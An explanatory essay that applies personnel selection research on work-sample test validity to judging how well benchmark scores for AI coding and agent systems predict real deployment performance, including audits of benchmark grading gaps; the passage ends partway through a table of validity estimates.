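# What personnel selection research teaches about predicting AI agents' performance at real work

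## Tests, job performance and the comparison with AI agents

Personnel selection is the study of how employers choose among applicants and how well their tests predict later work. It is a branch of industrial-organizational psychology, with studies going back to the first decade of the twentieth century. An employer hiring a programmer, for example, might give every applicant the same small, faulty program and two hours to repair it, then hire the one who repairs it best. Psychologists call this a work-sample test because the candidate does a sample of the job. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) counts work samples among the more valid predictors of job performance, but notes that estimates differ between meta-analyses (studies that pool many earlier studies).

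A company that wants an AI coding agent to fix bugs in its software may well start from a published score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes 642 tasks drawn from real software projects. For each task, the agent receives a copy of the project's code and a written description of the change needed, and produces a patch, which is a set of edits. Grading software applies the patch to a fresh copy of the code and runs tests that the agent has not seen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 87.2%. According to the paper, practitioners use SWE-Bench Pro scores to decide which agent to adopt.

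An employer hiring a person and a company deploying an AI agent both see a candidate do a few tasks under controlled conditions and infer how it will do on many others. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that decisions to deploy agents, and even safety certifications, rest on benchmark scores, and borrows a check from psychology: testing whether those scores correlate with performance in real use.

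### The terms of selection research

The predictor is the measure that the employer takes beforehand, here the mark on the repair exercise. The criterion is a measure of the later performance that she wants to forecast. In the studies that *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarized, the criterion was typically a supervisor's rating, though some researchers used production or sales records. Neither ratings nor records are the same thing as good work, a difficulty that has its own literature ("The criterion problem").

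The validity coefficient, usually written r, is the correlation between predictor and criterion across the people compared. To compute it, a researcher converts each person's test score and job performance into distances from the group's averages, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). The researcher then multiplies each person's two distances and averages the products to get r, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive if people who score above average on the test also tend to perform above average on the job, and near zero if test scores are unrelated to performance.

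Researchers collect the data in one of two ways. In a predictive study, they test applicants, wait, and then measure the performance of the ones the employer hired. In a concurrent study, they test people who already hold the job and compare the scores with their current performance. Concurrent studies are quicker, and they make up about 80% of studies across meta-analyses, according to *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

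The correlation found in such a study is the observed validity. It usually understates how well the test predicts performance among applicants. Supervisors' ratings, which serve as the criterion, are noisy, and this lowers the correlation. The people studied may also have a narrower spread of test scores than the people who applied, which usually lowers it too. Psychologists call this range restriction. Operational validity corrects for both problems. It estimates what the correlation would be among all applicants if the criterion were measured without error. It does not correct for error in the test itself, because the employer has to hire with the test as it is.

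Schmidt and Hunter estimated the operational validity of work-sample tests at .54, and Sackett and colleagues now estimate it at .33. A later section, "How the estimate for work samples fell from .54 to .33", explains the change. Here, the two estimates are good examples for considering how useful a correlation is.

### What a correlation of .33 is worth

The textbook way to interpret a correlation, r, is to square it, which gives the share of the variance in performance (the standard deviation squared) that goes with differences in test scores. That share is 29% at r = .54. At r = .33 it is 11%, and the other 89% goes with everything the exercise did not pick up.

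Variance is an awkward unit for someone with two applicants and one vacancy. She would sooner know how often the applicant with the higher score turns out to be the better performer. For two applicants drawn at random, the probability is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. A worthless test gives 50%, as a coin would, and a perfect one gives 100%. At r = .33 the higher scorer is the better performer about 61% of the time, and at r = .54 about 68%.

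The formula assumes that scores and performance together follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. The proof starts with the difference between two applicants' scores and the difference between their performance, which have the same correlation r as the original quantities. When both differences are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the performance difference equals r times the score difference plus √(1 − r²) times an independent random term with the same distribution. If the score difference is plotted against that random term, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The two differences have the same sign in two wedges, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing the wedges' combined angle by the full circle's 2π gives the formula.

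Many randomly chosen pairs of applicants have nearly equal scores, and for those pairs the test is little help in predicting who will perform better. It predicts better when the gap is wide. If two applicants score two standard deviations apart, the same assumptions give the higher scorer a 69% chance of being the better performer at r = .33 and an 82% chance at r = .54.

An applicant who scores one standard deviation above average on the test, ahead of about 84% of applicants, is expected to perform r standard deviations above average. Performance at that level is better than that of about 63% of the others if r = .33, and about 71% if r = .54. Individual performance varies widely around this expectation. At r = .33, the standard deviation of performance among applicants with identical scores is still 94% of that among all applicants.

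A correlation of .33 is still a decent result for two hours of testing. Schmidt and Hunter stress that the economic value of a selection method is directly proportional to r, if the other circumstances of the hiring stay the same. When r drops from .54 to .33, an employer therefore loses about two fifths of the gain over hiring at random. The squared figures, 29% and 11%, wrongly suggest a loss of nearly two thirds.

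The bell-curve assumption is less safe for AI agents because benchmark scores often bunch near the top. The eleven systems that Dan and colleagues tested on the full V2 set all scored between 87.2% and 99.4%. An analyst can avoid the assumption by counting pairs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so the chance that a randomly chosen pair is in the right order is (τ + 1)/2, whatever the shape of the distributions. For bivariate normal data, τ equals (2/π)·arcsin(r), so this formula gives the same result as the one based on r.

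### What counts as the candidate when the candidate is an AI agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it can't open a file or run a program by itself. An AI agent is a language model inside a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. The harness sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model replies with, for example, a command to search the code for a function name. The harness runs the command and sends back the output, and the model replies again. This repeats until the model signals that the work is finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or length.

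An agent evaluation is a set of tasks, with a scoring rule, used to test an agent before or outside deployment. Deployment means using the agent for real work, with real users and real consequences. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial and the logic that scores the attempt a grader. It also states that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness working together.

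*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) observes that public leaderboards list entries by the model's name, often without disclosing the harness. Yet *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% on the original SWE-Bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

Some gaps of this sort are noise. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment in which scores from ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same type, differed by up to 6 percentage points. They therefore ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed, to see whether changing the harness altered the score more than a rerun did. Mostly it did not, and no harness led on every model. In the exceptions, the harness OpenCode trailed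 the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model, but with another it led one of them by 14 points on a set of 45 hard tasks. So a company can't score the model and the harness separately and add up the results, and has to assess the two together as one candidate.

### Ranking candidates and predicting how often they succeed

People can read a benchmark score as a comparison, where an agent with 80% will do better in deployment than one with 60%, or as an absolute prediction, where the agent with 60% will succeed on 60% of the real tasks that a company gives it. They switch between these readings without noticing, but a validity coefficient bears only on the comparison.

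The reason is that r uses distances from the group's average, so it stays the same when every score drops by the same amount or shrinks by the same factor. Suppose three agents score 90%, 70% and 50% on a benchmark and then succeed on 45%, 35% and 25% of real tasks. The correlation is 1, but each benchmark score is twice the agent's real success rate. The reverse can also happen. If three agents score 55%, 60% and 65% and then succeed on 65%, 60% and 55% of real tasks, the average is the same but the ranking is reversed.

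Selection psychologists have seldom had to worry about people reading a test score as the share of a job that an applicant will do, because test scores and job performance are measured on unrelated scales. Nobody supposes that an applicant who scores 60 points on a repair exercise will do 60% of the job. People naturally read an AI agent's benchmark score this way because it is already a percentage of tasks solved, which sounds like a description of work.

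In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR tested that reading by examining whether a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of real issues in open-source software. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches written by AI models without knowing where each patch came from. They also reviewed human patches that the projects had accepted years before and passed only 68% of them, so METR scaled the models' results to that baseline. The maintainers' acceptance rate was still, on average, about 24 percentage points below the automated score. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to revise their patches after criticism, as a human contributor would. The acceptance rate also rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score, though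 METR treats this finding as only suggestive. METR states that it does not deny that benchmarks can be used to compare models.

A shortfall that affects every agent equally doesn't change the ranking. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reports such a case in AgentRewardBench, a collection of agent runs with expert verdicts. Under one definition of what the score should estimate, every agent's score falls but the order stays the same. Shortfalls can also differ between agents. METR's maintainers found the code quality of OpenAI's GPT-5 substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models, and a large enough gap of this kind would change the ranking.

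Predicted rankings seem to hold up better than predicted scores. Ndzomga tried to predict agents' results on a full benchmark from their results on a subset of its tasks. Across several ways of choosing which agents to hold out, the best subsets gave rank correlations between .90 and .96, but the share of variance in actual scores that the predictions accounted for fell from .90 to .54 in the worst case. The study predicted results on a benchmark from part of the same benchmark, which is much easier than predicting performance in deployment.

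A company choosing between two agents needs to know which one will perform better. To decide whether the chosen agent can work without a human reviewer, or how many reviewers to keep, the company needs to know how well that agent will perform, and even a validity coefficient of 1 would not establish that.

### The correspondences, and where they first break down

| Role in the forecast | Hiring a programmer | Choosing a coding agent |
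|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Applicant | Model with its harness |
| Predictor | Score on a work sample | Score on benchmark tasks |
| Performance to forecast | The job | Deployment |
| Criterion | Supervisor's rating | User's or reviewer's judgement |

The comparison is looser in the lower rows than in the upper ones. A benchmark usually covers only part of the work. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, note that SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix an issue but leaves out the code review and release that follow. Users may also judge an agent by things that a success rate doesn't measure. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* names the cost of each solved task, the time it takes, and how much supervision the agent needs.

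Other differences arise because agents are software. An employer who hires an applicant gets one worker, while a company can run as many copies of an agent as it will pay for. Those copies share the same weaknesses, so a bad choice affects all of them, whereas one bad hire in a large intake of people does little harm to the average. An agent's software also changes often. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, so the agent that a company deploys may already differ from the one that was tested.

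Agents can also repeat a test without remembering it. An applicant who has done the repair exercise remembers it, so a second attempt would partly measure practice. A harness can start every trial from the same files with no record of earlier attempts. Repeated trials can then show whether an agent always completes a task or completes it three times in four, which a single work sample can't. The difference is large in deployment. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each trial has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

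Testing an agent repeatedly is also cheap, at least compared with a day of an applicant's and an assessor's time. In the data that Ndzomga compiled, the median cost of running one agent through fifty tasks was $163 for SWE-bench Verified and $22 for airline customer service, although one run on GAIA, a test of general assistance, cost $2,829. Repeated trials make each agent's score more precise, but a validity coefficient is a correlation across agents, so its precision also depends on how many agents are tested. Schmidt and Hunter attributed much of the disagreement among early validity studies to small samples, usually 40 to 70 employees. Seven of the eight benchmarks in Ndzomga's data have results for between 13 and 38 agents, many of them variants that share a harness.

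## What makes a test a sample of the job

Testing more agents makes the estimate of a test's validity more precise, but it doesn't make the test more valid. Validity depends partly on what candidates do in the test. An employer hiring a mechanic can give applicants arithmetic and dexterity tests, or ask them to repair a broken gearbox. Many psychologists expect the repair to predict job performance better because it is part of the job.

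### Signs and samples

The usual terms for this contrast, sign and sample, come from Wernimont and Campbell (1968). An employer uses a test as a sign when she takes the score to indicate a trait, such as mechanical aptitude, that she expects to show in the work. She uses it as a sample when the candidate does some of what the job requires during the test. *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991) recounts their argument that past performance is the best predictor of future performance and that psychologists had relied too much on signs. They advised searching an applicant's work history for examples of the behaviour that the job requires, and using a work sample or a simulation if the history has none.

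Samples also require fewer inferences. With a dexterity test, the employer must infer the person's dexterity from the score, then infer from that dexterity how well the person will repair gearboxes. The forecast fails if the test measures dexterity badly or if dexterity matters little in the job. If the test is itself a gearbox repair, she only has to infer how well the person will repair other gearboxes.

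According to Smith, Asher and Sciarrino (1974) proposed that a test predicts better the more points it has in common with the job. A dexterity test has one point in common with a mechanic's work, and a miniature replica of the work has many. In the studies they reviewed, work samples involving physical tasks predicted job proficiency better than any other kind of predictor except biographical information.

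They also saw that this result had other possible explanations. Aptitudes may interact. Finding a fault may take both patience and an understanding of the mechanism, with neither much use alone, and adding separate scores for the two would miss that. A work sample may also reveal working habits that aptitude tests don't measure. Or it may simply identify people who have done the job before, which would make it a poor way to choose among beginners. An AI agent's nearest equivalent to such experience is training on similar problems. If that training is what raises its benchmark score, the score should predict its work on familiar kinds of software better than its work on a company's unusual in-house code.

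The same score can be a sign or a sample, depending on what it is used to predict. A company that picks a coding agent by its SWE-Bench Pro score treats the score as a sample. If the company takes that score as evidence of general ability and puts the agent to work on contracts, it treats the score as a sign. The agent may do well, but the test no longer resembles the job, so the company needs other evidence that the ability carries over.

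### The definition and what it excludes

Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005) defined work-sample tests strictly to decide which studies to pool in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*. Under their definition, applicants perform a selected set of actual tasks that resemble those of the job physically, psychologically or both. Every applicant follows the same procedure, and experts in the occupation help develop the scoring.

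This excludes written tests of job knowledge and questions about what the applicant would do. In a work sample, a programmer would have to find a memory leak, rather than answer multiple-choice questions about memory management or explain how she would track the leak down. According to Roth and colleagues, the earlier reviewers Asher and Sciarrino used a looser definition, which included job-knowledge tests and situational judgement tests, which describe an incident at work and ask for the best response. The distinction seems to matter, since scores on work samples and situational judgement tests correlated at only .13, although that figure is based on data from just three studies.

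Some well-known AI benchmarks also fall outside the definition. MMLU, for example, is a large set of multiple-choice questions, much like a written knowledge test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish such tests from agentic benchmarks, in which success means completing a task from start to finish. SWE-Bench Pro is an agentic benchmark.

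For an agent, though, the test needs to resemble the agent's own deployment rather than a human's working day. It doesn't matter that the agent edits files by text command while a programmer uses a screen and keyboard. But if the company will run the agent with different tools or permissions from those in the test, the test resembles the job less closely, even when the tasks are identical.

### How the US military built its hands-on tests

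In the 1980s the US armed forces built hands-on tests for 28 military occupations to find out whether their entrance test predicted how well recruits would do their jobs. The hands-on tests were the criterion rather than the predictor, but tests for either purpose are built in much the same way. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes the method in detail.

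The test builders began with job analysis, which means listing the tasks that make up a job and finding out how often workers do each one and how important and how difficult it is. Analysts watch people work, interview them and their supervisors, and send questionnaires. The Air Force's questionnaire for jet engine mechanics had 559 questions about tasks alone.

Nobody can test hundreds of tasks, so the next stage is to choose among them. The Army started with about 800 tasks for each job. Three experts removed about half of them, which were out of date or not usually done by soldiers in their first term. Project staff then dropped tasks that soldiers did rarely or only in restricted posts, leaving 150. Fifteen experts ranked these by their importance in a European war, sorted them into groups of similar tasks and estimated how many soldiers in a typical group of ten could do each one. The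 project's scientists used this information to choose 30 tasks per job, 15 of them suitable for hands-on testing.

Finally, the builders broke each task into steps that a trained observer could mark as pass or fail. To inspect a grenade launcher, a marine had to point the weapon down range, set the selector to safe, remove the magazine, check for ammunition and so on. The score for the task was the percentage of steps done correctly. An observer couldn't see some steps, such as a sailor reading a gauge in a ship's engine room, so the sailor had to touch the gauge and tell the observer what it showed.

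At every stage, the test builders favoured tasks that were easy to test. The Marine Corps would have needed 368 minutes to test one area of the infantryman's job, two thirds of it for constructing a fighting hole, so it cut the digging. The Army's group of infantry tasks called "to shoot" covered loading, clearing and maintaining weapons, but not firing them. The National Research Council concluded that the builders had selected tasks mainly for how easily they could be tested, and it was uneasy about how well the finished tests represented each job. Experts had also disagreed considerably about which tasks mattered.

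Choosing tasks at random from the full list would have given firmer grounds for generalizing. Someone's average score on a random sample of tasks estimates their average over the whole list with a calculable margin of error, whereas a hand-picked set has no such guarantee. The services mostly avoided random sampling because they feared the tests would look arbitrary to the military community.

### Which occupations agent benchmarks cover

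Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, did something like a job analysis in reverse. They started with 72,342 tasks from 43 existing benchmarks and looked for the jobs those tasks belong to, using 1,016 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and what workers do in them. Because many benchmarks contain many similar tasks, they sampled 10,288 and had a language model match each one to categories of work. On 90 examples that human annotators checked, agreement was about 90%.

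They found that the tasks were heavily concentrated in the "computer and mathematical" domain, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and legal work 0.3%. Yet they estimate that 70% to 88% of the work in these three fields is digital, so agents could in principle attempt it. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to benchmark builders' preference for work that is easy to specify and verify; the military's test builders left out the fighting hole for similar reasons.

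The exact percentages depend on which benchmarks the researchers included and how many tasks they took from each, usually 300 at most. Their coverage figures are also generous, because a single task is enough to count a category as reached. By that standard, the benchmarks together reach 56.5% of the categories in the classification of work domains.

The imbalance matters when someone cites coding scores as evidence about work in general, but it matters little to a company choosing a coding agent, which needs only a sample of coding.

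### What the scoring leaves out

A task taken directly from the job can still be a poor sample of it if the scoring covers only part of the result. Hua and colleagues propose that benchmark builders report four things about each task. The table applies them to an example from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark.

| Field | What it records | The example |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work | Following a procedure and keeping records |
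| Tested setting | Materials, tools, role and starting point | A local file of users, login details and a simulated cloud service |
| Required work product | What the next person or system needs | A working script and an uploaded copy of the users' records |
| Evaluated result | What the scoring checks | The script runs and puts a non-empty file of the right format in the right place |

The agent's task is to write a script that uploads the file users.csv to a dated location in cloud storage. None of the benchmark's six tests for this task compares the uploaded records with the original file. The researchers wrote three faulty variants of the benchmark's correct solution. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row of the file, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. When the researchers added one check that compared the uploaded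 rows with users.csv, the correct script still passed and the faulty ones failed.

Hua and colleagues call this an evaluation gap, because the task's own instructions require the upload to match the file. If a requirement comes only from the wider job, they call its absence from the test a scope boundary. For example, one task in OpenAI's benchmark GDPval is to create a tool for assessing the risk of grant applicants. In a real office someone would have to approve and archive the tool, but neither the task nor the benchmark's stated aim mentions this. The score is still sound for the task as set, but it is not evidence that an agent can manage the whole grant review process.

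An October 2026 audit covered the tests for all 25 public tasks in the part of APEX-SWE where agents connect several software services. In 12 tasks, the tests checked all the content in the main deliverable that the source data determined. They checked some of it in 10 tasks and none of it in 3. So in 13 tasks, an agent could change some of that content and still pass. One of these tasks is to archive customer-support tickets. A script passed all 14 of its tests without contacting the ticketing system, by uploading a table with headings but no rows and reporting zero archived tickets.

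The researchers confirmed the problem by running scripts for two tasks and judged the other eleven from the test code. Their audit shows that wrong work can pass, but not how often agents submit it. If they rarely do, the scores may be nearly right. Most of the gaps (11 of the 13 tasks) are in tasks that call for collections of many records, where checking every entry takes more effort than checking that a file exists. The military's observers, who marked each step as they watched it, would have noticed that nobody had opened the ticketing system.

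Faulty scoring is common in other benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues examined ten and found that in seven the scoring could misjudge whether the agent had completed the task. Seven of the ten also had flawed tasks, which an agent could pass without the ability being tested or fail despite having it. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer service, some requests are impossible to grant, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring counted an empty response to these as a success. An agent that did nothing scored 38%, more than one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Such errors can also change rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite research that found inadequate tests had made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions on SWE-bench Verified incorrect.

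### Tasks without their surroundings

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, covers three tests of digital work other than coding. GDPval has tasks that experts devised for 44 occupations, and they take people an average of 7 hours. The Remote Labor Index uses past projects by freelancers on the platform Upwork, which took an average of 29 hours. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law that take an average of 2 hours. The tasks are as long as most employers' tests or much longer.

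The tasks are also, in the reviewers' words, "well-defined and relatively self-contained". The agent receives one set of instructions and hands in one result. It can't ask what the client meant, and nobody sends back a draft with comments. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the information the task needs. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant duplicate files and unfinished projects, but like the others it leaves out the company's policies and strategy, which an employee would have to keep in mind. Brand and Burnham point out that a clean brief is more realistic for freelancers, whose projects come with less context. A test designed this way can therefore be a good sample of a freelancer's job even if it is a poor sample of an employee's.

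The need for testable tasks also shaped these benchmarks. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it leans towards design and video. APEX-Agents uses tasks that were revised to make them harder for AI models, and Brand and Burnham are unsure how far the revisions took the tasks from ordinary work.

A test can also be harder than the job for reasons unrelated to the job. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual, warned that miniature equipment may demand finer movements than full-sized equipment does. Brand and Burnham suspect a similar problem in APEX-Agents, whose harness gives the model 79 special tools. Many of these repackage well-known programming tools, which the model could probably use better in their original form.

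The reviewers expect progress on the three benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. They think high scores would mean that professionals delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, not that agents can take over whole jobs. They based this judgement on reading the tasks and scoring methods, and did not compare scores with any measure of usefulness at work.

### From resemblance to prediction

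Content validity is a demonstrated link between the content of a test and the content of a job. It gives a reason to expect test scores to correlate with job performance, but someone has to measure performance to find out how large the correlation is. Psychologists call this statistical relationship criterion-related validity. Material from the EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, describes both kinds of validity as ways to show that a test is related to a job. Some test builders have treated resemblance to the job as sufficient, reasoning that if they choose tasks carefully enough to represent its important parts, validity "should be axiomatic", as the National Research Council puts it.

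Tests modelled on a job sometimes don't correlate with performance in it. Smith describes a 1971 study by Inskeep of sewing machine operators, who took three tests based on steps in making shirts. They aligned pieces of cloth and clipped them together, threaded ten needles, and sewed along a pattern on a production machine geared to run slowly. Their times correlated with their piece-rate earnings at −.02, −.06 and −.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Inskeep offered no explanation, and Smith suspects that earnings were a poor measure of performance. The tests may also have been at fault. For instance, operators who can control a fast machine have less chance to stand out on a slowed one.

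Even a perfect sample of part of a job leaves a lot open. Suppose that a test measures performance on the sampled part without error, and that this part has weight w in overall performance. If performance on the sampled part and on the rest of the job has the same spread, and the two correlate at ρ, then the test's correlation with overall performance is

(w + (1 − w)ρ) / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)ρ)

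Suppose the sampled part is a quarter of the job. Performance on it then correlates .69 with performance on the whole job if ρ, the correlation between performance on the sampled part and on the rest, is .5, but only .32 if ρ is 0. The test resembles the job equally well in both cases, and nobody can tell by inspecting the tasks whether candidates who are good at the sampled part also tend to be good at the rest. For example, an agent that excels at well-specified tasks may still be bad at working out what a client wants.

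A test that represents the job well may also fail to separate the candidates. If the job consists mostly of routine repairs that every applicant can do, they will all get nearly the same score. The National Research Council notes that tasks on which workers barely differ are of little value for selection. Benchmark builders who want to rank agents therefore have reason to prefer hard tasks, but the percentage of hard tasks an agent solves doesn't estimate how much ordinary work it would complete. A benchmark meant to predict that would need different tasks.

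A test can correlate highly with a criterion because the two are similar. In a 1982 review that Smith summarizes, Robertson and Kandola found a median correlation of .49 between tests of physical skill and measures of job performance that were themselves work samples, usually longer ones of the same kind. They cautioned that such figures may show only how consistently people perform on two similar tests. The same caution applies to any correlation between two coding benchmarks, or between part of a benchmark and the whole, as in Ndzomga's study. To find out whether a benchmark predicts performance in deployment, researchers have to measure that performance.

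## How the estimate for work samples fell from .54 to .33

Many studies have compared people's work-sample scores with their job performance. From 1984 to 2005, the standard estimate of the correlation was .54, slightly higher than for any other predictor. The estimate is now .33. It fell because reviewers discarded unsound older studies and added newer ones, which had found weaker correlations, not because the tests got worse.

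### Where the .54 came from

In 1974, Asher and Sciarrino reviewed more than 60 studies of work samples. As Smith explains, they divided the tests into motor tests, in which candidates handle things, and verbal tests, which involve language or people. The motor tests included repairing a gearbox and tracing an electrical circuit. The verbal tests included writing business letters, role-playing telephone calls to customers, and a test of common legal facts for law students. Of the correlations between motor tests and job proficiency, 70% were at least .40 and 43% were at least .50. For verbal tests, the shares were 41% and 21%.

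Ten years later, *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984) reported the same review's average correlations with job proficiency as .62 for motor tests and .45 for verbal ones. Its comparison of predictors has a single entry for work samples, .54, with no standard deviation and no count of studies or people. The next line, for ability tests, gives .53 with a standard deviation, 425 correlations and 32,124 people. Hunter and Hunter don't explain where the .54 came from, but the midpoint of .62 and .45 is .535, so they probably averaged the two.

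The averages are higher than Asher and Sciarrino's percentages suggest because Hunter and Hunter corrected for noise in the measures of performance. For supervisors' ratings, they divided the observed correlation by √.60, or about .77. Without this correction, the averages are .48 for motor tests and .35 for verbal tests. Both fit the percentages, which put the median motor correlation between .40 and .50 and the median verbal one between .30 and .40. Removing the same correction from the .54 gives an observed correlation of about .42.

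Other evidence from the same year was less favourable. In *Metaanalyses of Validity Studies Published Between 1964 and 1982*, Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984) pooled results from two leading journals. They found only seven correlations between work samples and performance ratings, covering 384 people. The average was .32, which they did not correct because few studies reported the information needed. Hunter and Hunter's correction would raise it to .41, still well below .54. This evidence was also weak, because with 384 people, sampling error alone could easily move the observed average by .09 either way.

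Smith compared the two reviews in 1991, using the .38 that Schmitt and colleagues had found for work samples across all criteria, including wages and grades. He suggested that the .54 might be higher because Hunter and Hunter had drawn on unpublished studies. He didn't mention that Hunter and Hunter had corrected their figure and Schmitt and colleagues had not. That difference must account for part of the gap.

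In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter repeated the .54 estimate, citing Hunter and Hunter, in a table of 19 selection methods that put mental ability tests at .51. They described work samples as slightly more valid than mental ability tests but much more expensive, and usable only with applicants who already know the job. They calculated that adding a work sample to a mental ability test could raise validity from .51 to .63. The US Office of Personnel Management, which advises federal agencies on hiring, lists Schmidt and Hunter's paper in the references for *Work Samples and Simulations*, but not the 2005 review that overturned the .54 estimate.

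### What was wrong with the old studies

Roth and colleagues wrote that review, *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*. They wanted to check the studies behind each earlier estimate, but Hunter and Hunter had left no record of which studies they used. They could check Asher and Sciarrino's review, which had serious problems.

One was its loose definition of a work sample, which let in tests of job knowledge and situational judgement. Hunter and Hunter themselves wrote that the verbal work samples "differ little from job knowledge tests", and their average for verbal tests, .45, is close to the .48 they give for job knowledge. The loose definition made it unclear what the .54 described, but it probably didn't inflate the number, because the verbal tests correlated less with job proficiency than the motor tests did.

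The other two problems, extreme groups and contaminated ratings, do inflate correlations.

### Dropping the middle third

Some researchers had analysed only the highest and lowest thirds of the people they studied, whose scores were more spread out than those of the full group. Roth and colleagues call this effect range enhancement, the reverse of range restriction.

Suppose test scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The middle third of people score between −.43 and +.43, so close to the average that they contribute only about 2% of the total squared distance from it. Removing them leaves 98% of the squared distance but only 67% of the people, so the variance rises from 1 to about .98/.67 = 1.47, and the standard deviation rises to √1.47, or about 1.21.

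The relationship between scores and performance hasn't changed. One extra point on the test still goes with the same expected gain in performance, and people with the same score still differ from one another as much as before. But when scores are more spread out, they account for a larger share of the differences in performance. If the standard deviation of scores grows by a factor k, a correlation of r becomes

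kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

When k is 1.21, a true correlation of .30 rises to .36, and one of .50 rises to .57. The result is the same if the researchers choose the extreme groups by job performance instead of test score. An employer who relied on the .36 would overestimate the test's value by about a fifth, because she has to choose among all her applicants, including the middling ones.

Narrower groups inflate the correlation much more. If researchers keep only the top and bottom tenths, a correlation of .30 becomes .49.

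### Raters who knew the score

In other studies, the people who judged job performance knew the test scores or had given the test themselves, which is a form of criterion contamination. A supervisor who watched a mechanic repair a gearbox perfectly during the test may remember it when she rates his work six months later. Her rating then partly reflects the test result, so it will correlate with the test even if the test has nothing to do with the job.

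Roth and colleagues found six correlations of this kind, which averaged .69, compared with .26 in the studies that passed the review's checks. An average of .69 is too high to be credible. If it came from supervisors' ratings, the usual correction would raise it to .89, which would mean that a short test accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in job performance.

Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because some of the six correlations were with success in training rather than job performance. Still, a few contaminated studies can distort the average of a small collection. If 24 sound studies average .26 and six contaminated ones average .69, all 30 average .35.

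### The new estimate

Roth and colleagues kept a study only if its test met their definition of a work sample, its analysis included the middle of the range, and the person rating job performance had neither scored nor supervised the test. That left 54 studies. The average observed correlation between test scores and job performance ratings was .26, or .33 after correction for noise in the ratings.

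Among the studies that passed these checks, the older ones gave higher figures. Those published up to 1982 averaged .31, or .40 after correction, while later ones averaged .25, or .31 after correction. About .14 of the fall from .54 to .33 is therefore the difference between the old estimate and the corrected average for the older studies that passed, and the other .07 comes from adding the newer ones. This division is rough because the older studies that Roth and colleagues kept are not simply Asher and Sciarrino's collection with the bad ones removed. The checks also can't explain why the newer studies found less, since both groups had passed them.

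The observed correlation between work samples and job performance was the same to within .01 whether performance was measured objectively or by ratings. Military and civilian studies gave similar results, and there was no clear trend from simple jobs to complex ones.

Roth and colleagues couldn't compare job applicants with existing employees, because only one study had tested applicants. The standard estimate comes almost entirely from the other 53, which were concurrent studies of people already doing the job, so it may overstate how well the tests predict applicants' performance. A mechanic with ten years' experience will probably beat a recent recruit both on the test and at work, which raises the correlation but doesn't help an employer choose among applicants with equal experience. Schmitt and colleagues raised this possibility after finding that, for tests of all kinds, the average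 correlation was .34 in concurrent studies and .30 in predictive studies, or .26 when the employer had used the scores in hiring.

Work samples also overlap with mental ability tests. The two correlated at .32 in Roth and colleagues' data, and military studies that corrected for range restriction suggest the figure could be as high as .48 among applicants. The more they overlap, the less an employer who already has an ability score learns from a work sample. Roth and colleagues found that adding a work sample to an ability test raised the correlation with performance by .06, half the gain that Schmidt and Hunter had calculated. They couldn't correct the .06 for range restriction, so it is also approximate.

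### The current ranking

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-estimated the validity of 25 selection measures. For work samples, it adopted Roth and colleagues' estimate of .33. The table compares some of its estimates with Schmidt and Hunter's.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Standard deviation | Lower 80% credibility value |
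|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .19 | .18 |
| Job-knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | .13 | .23 |
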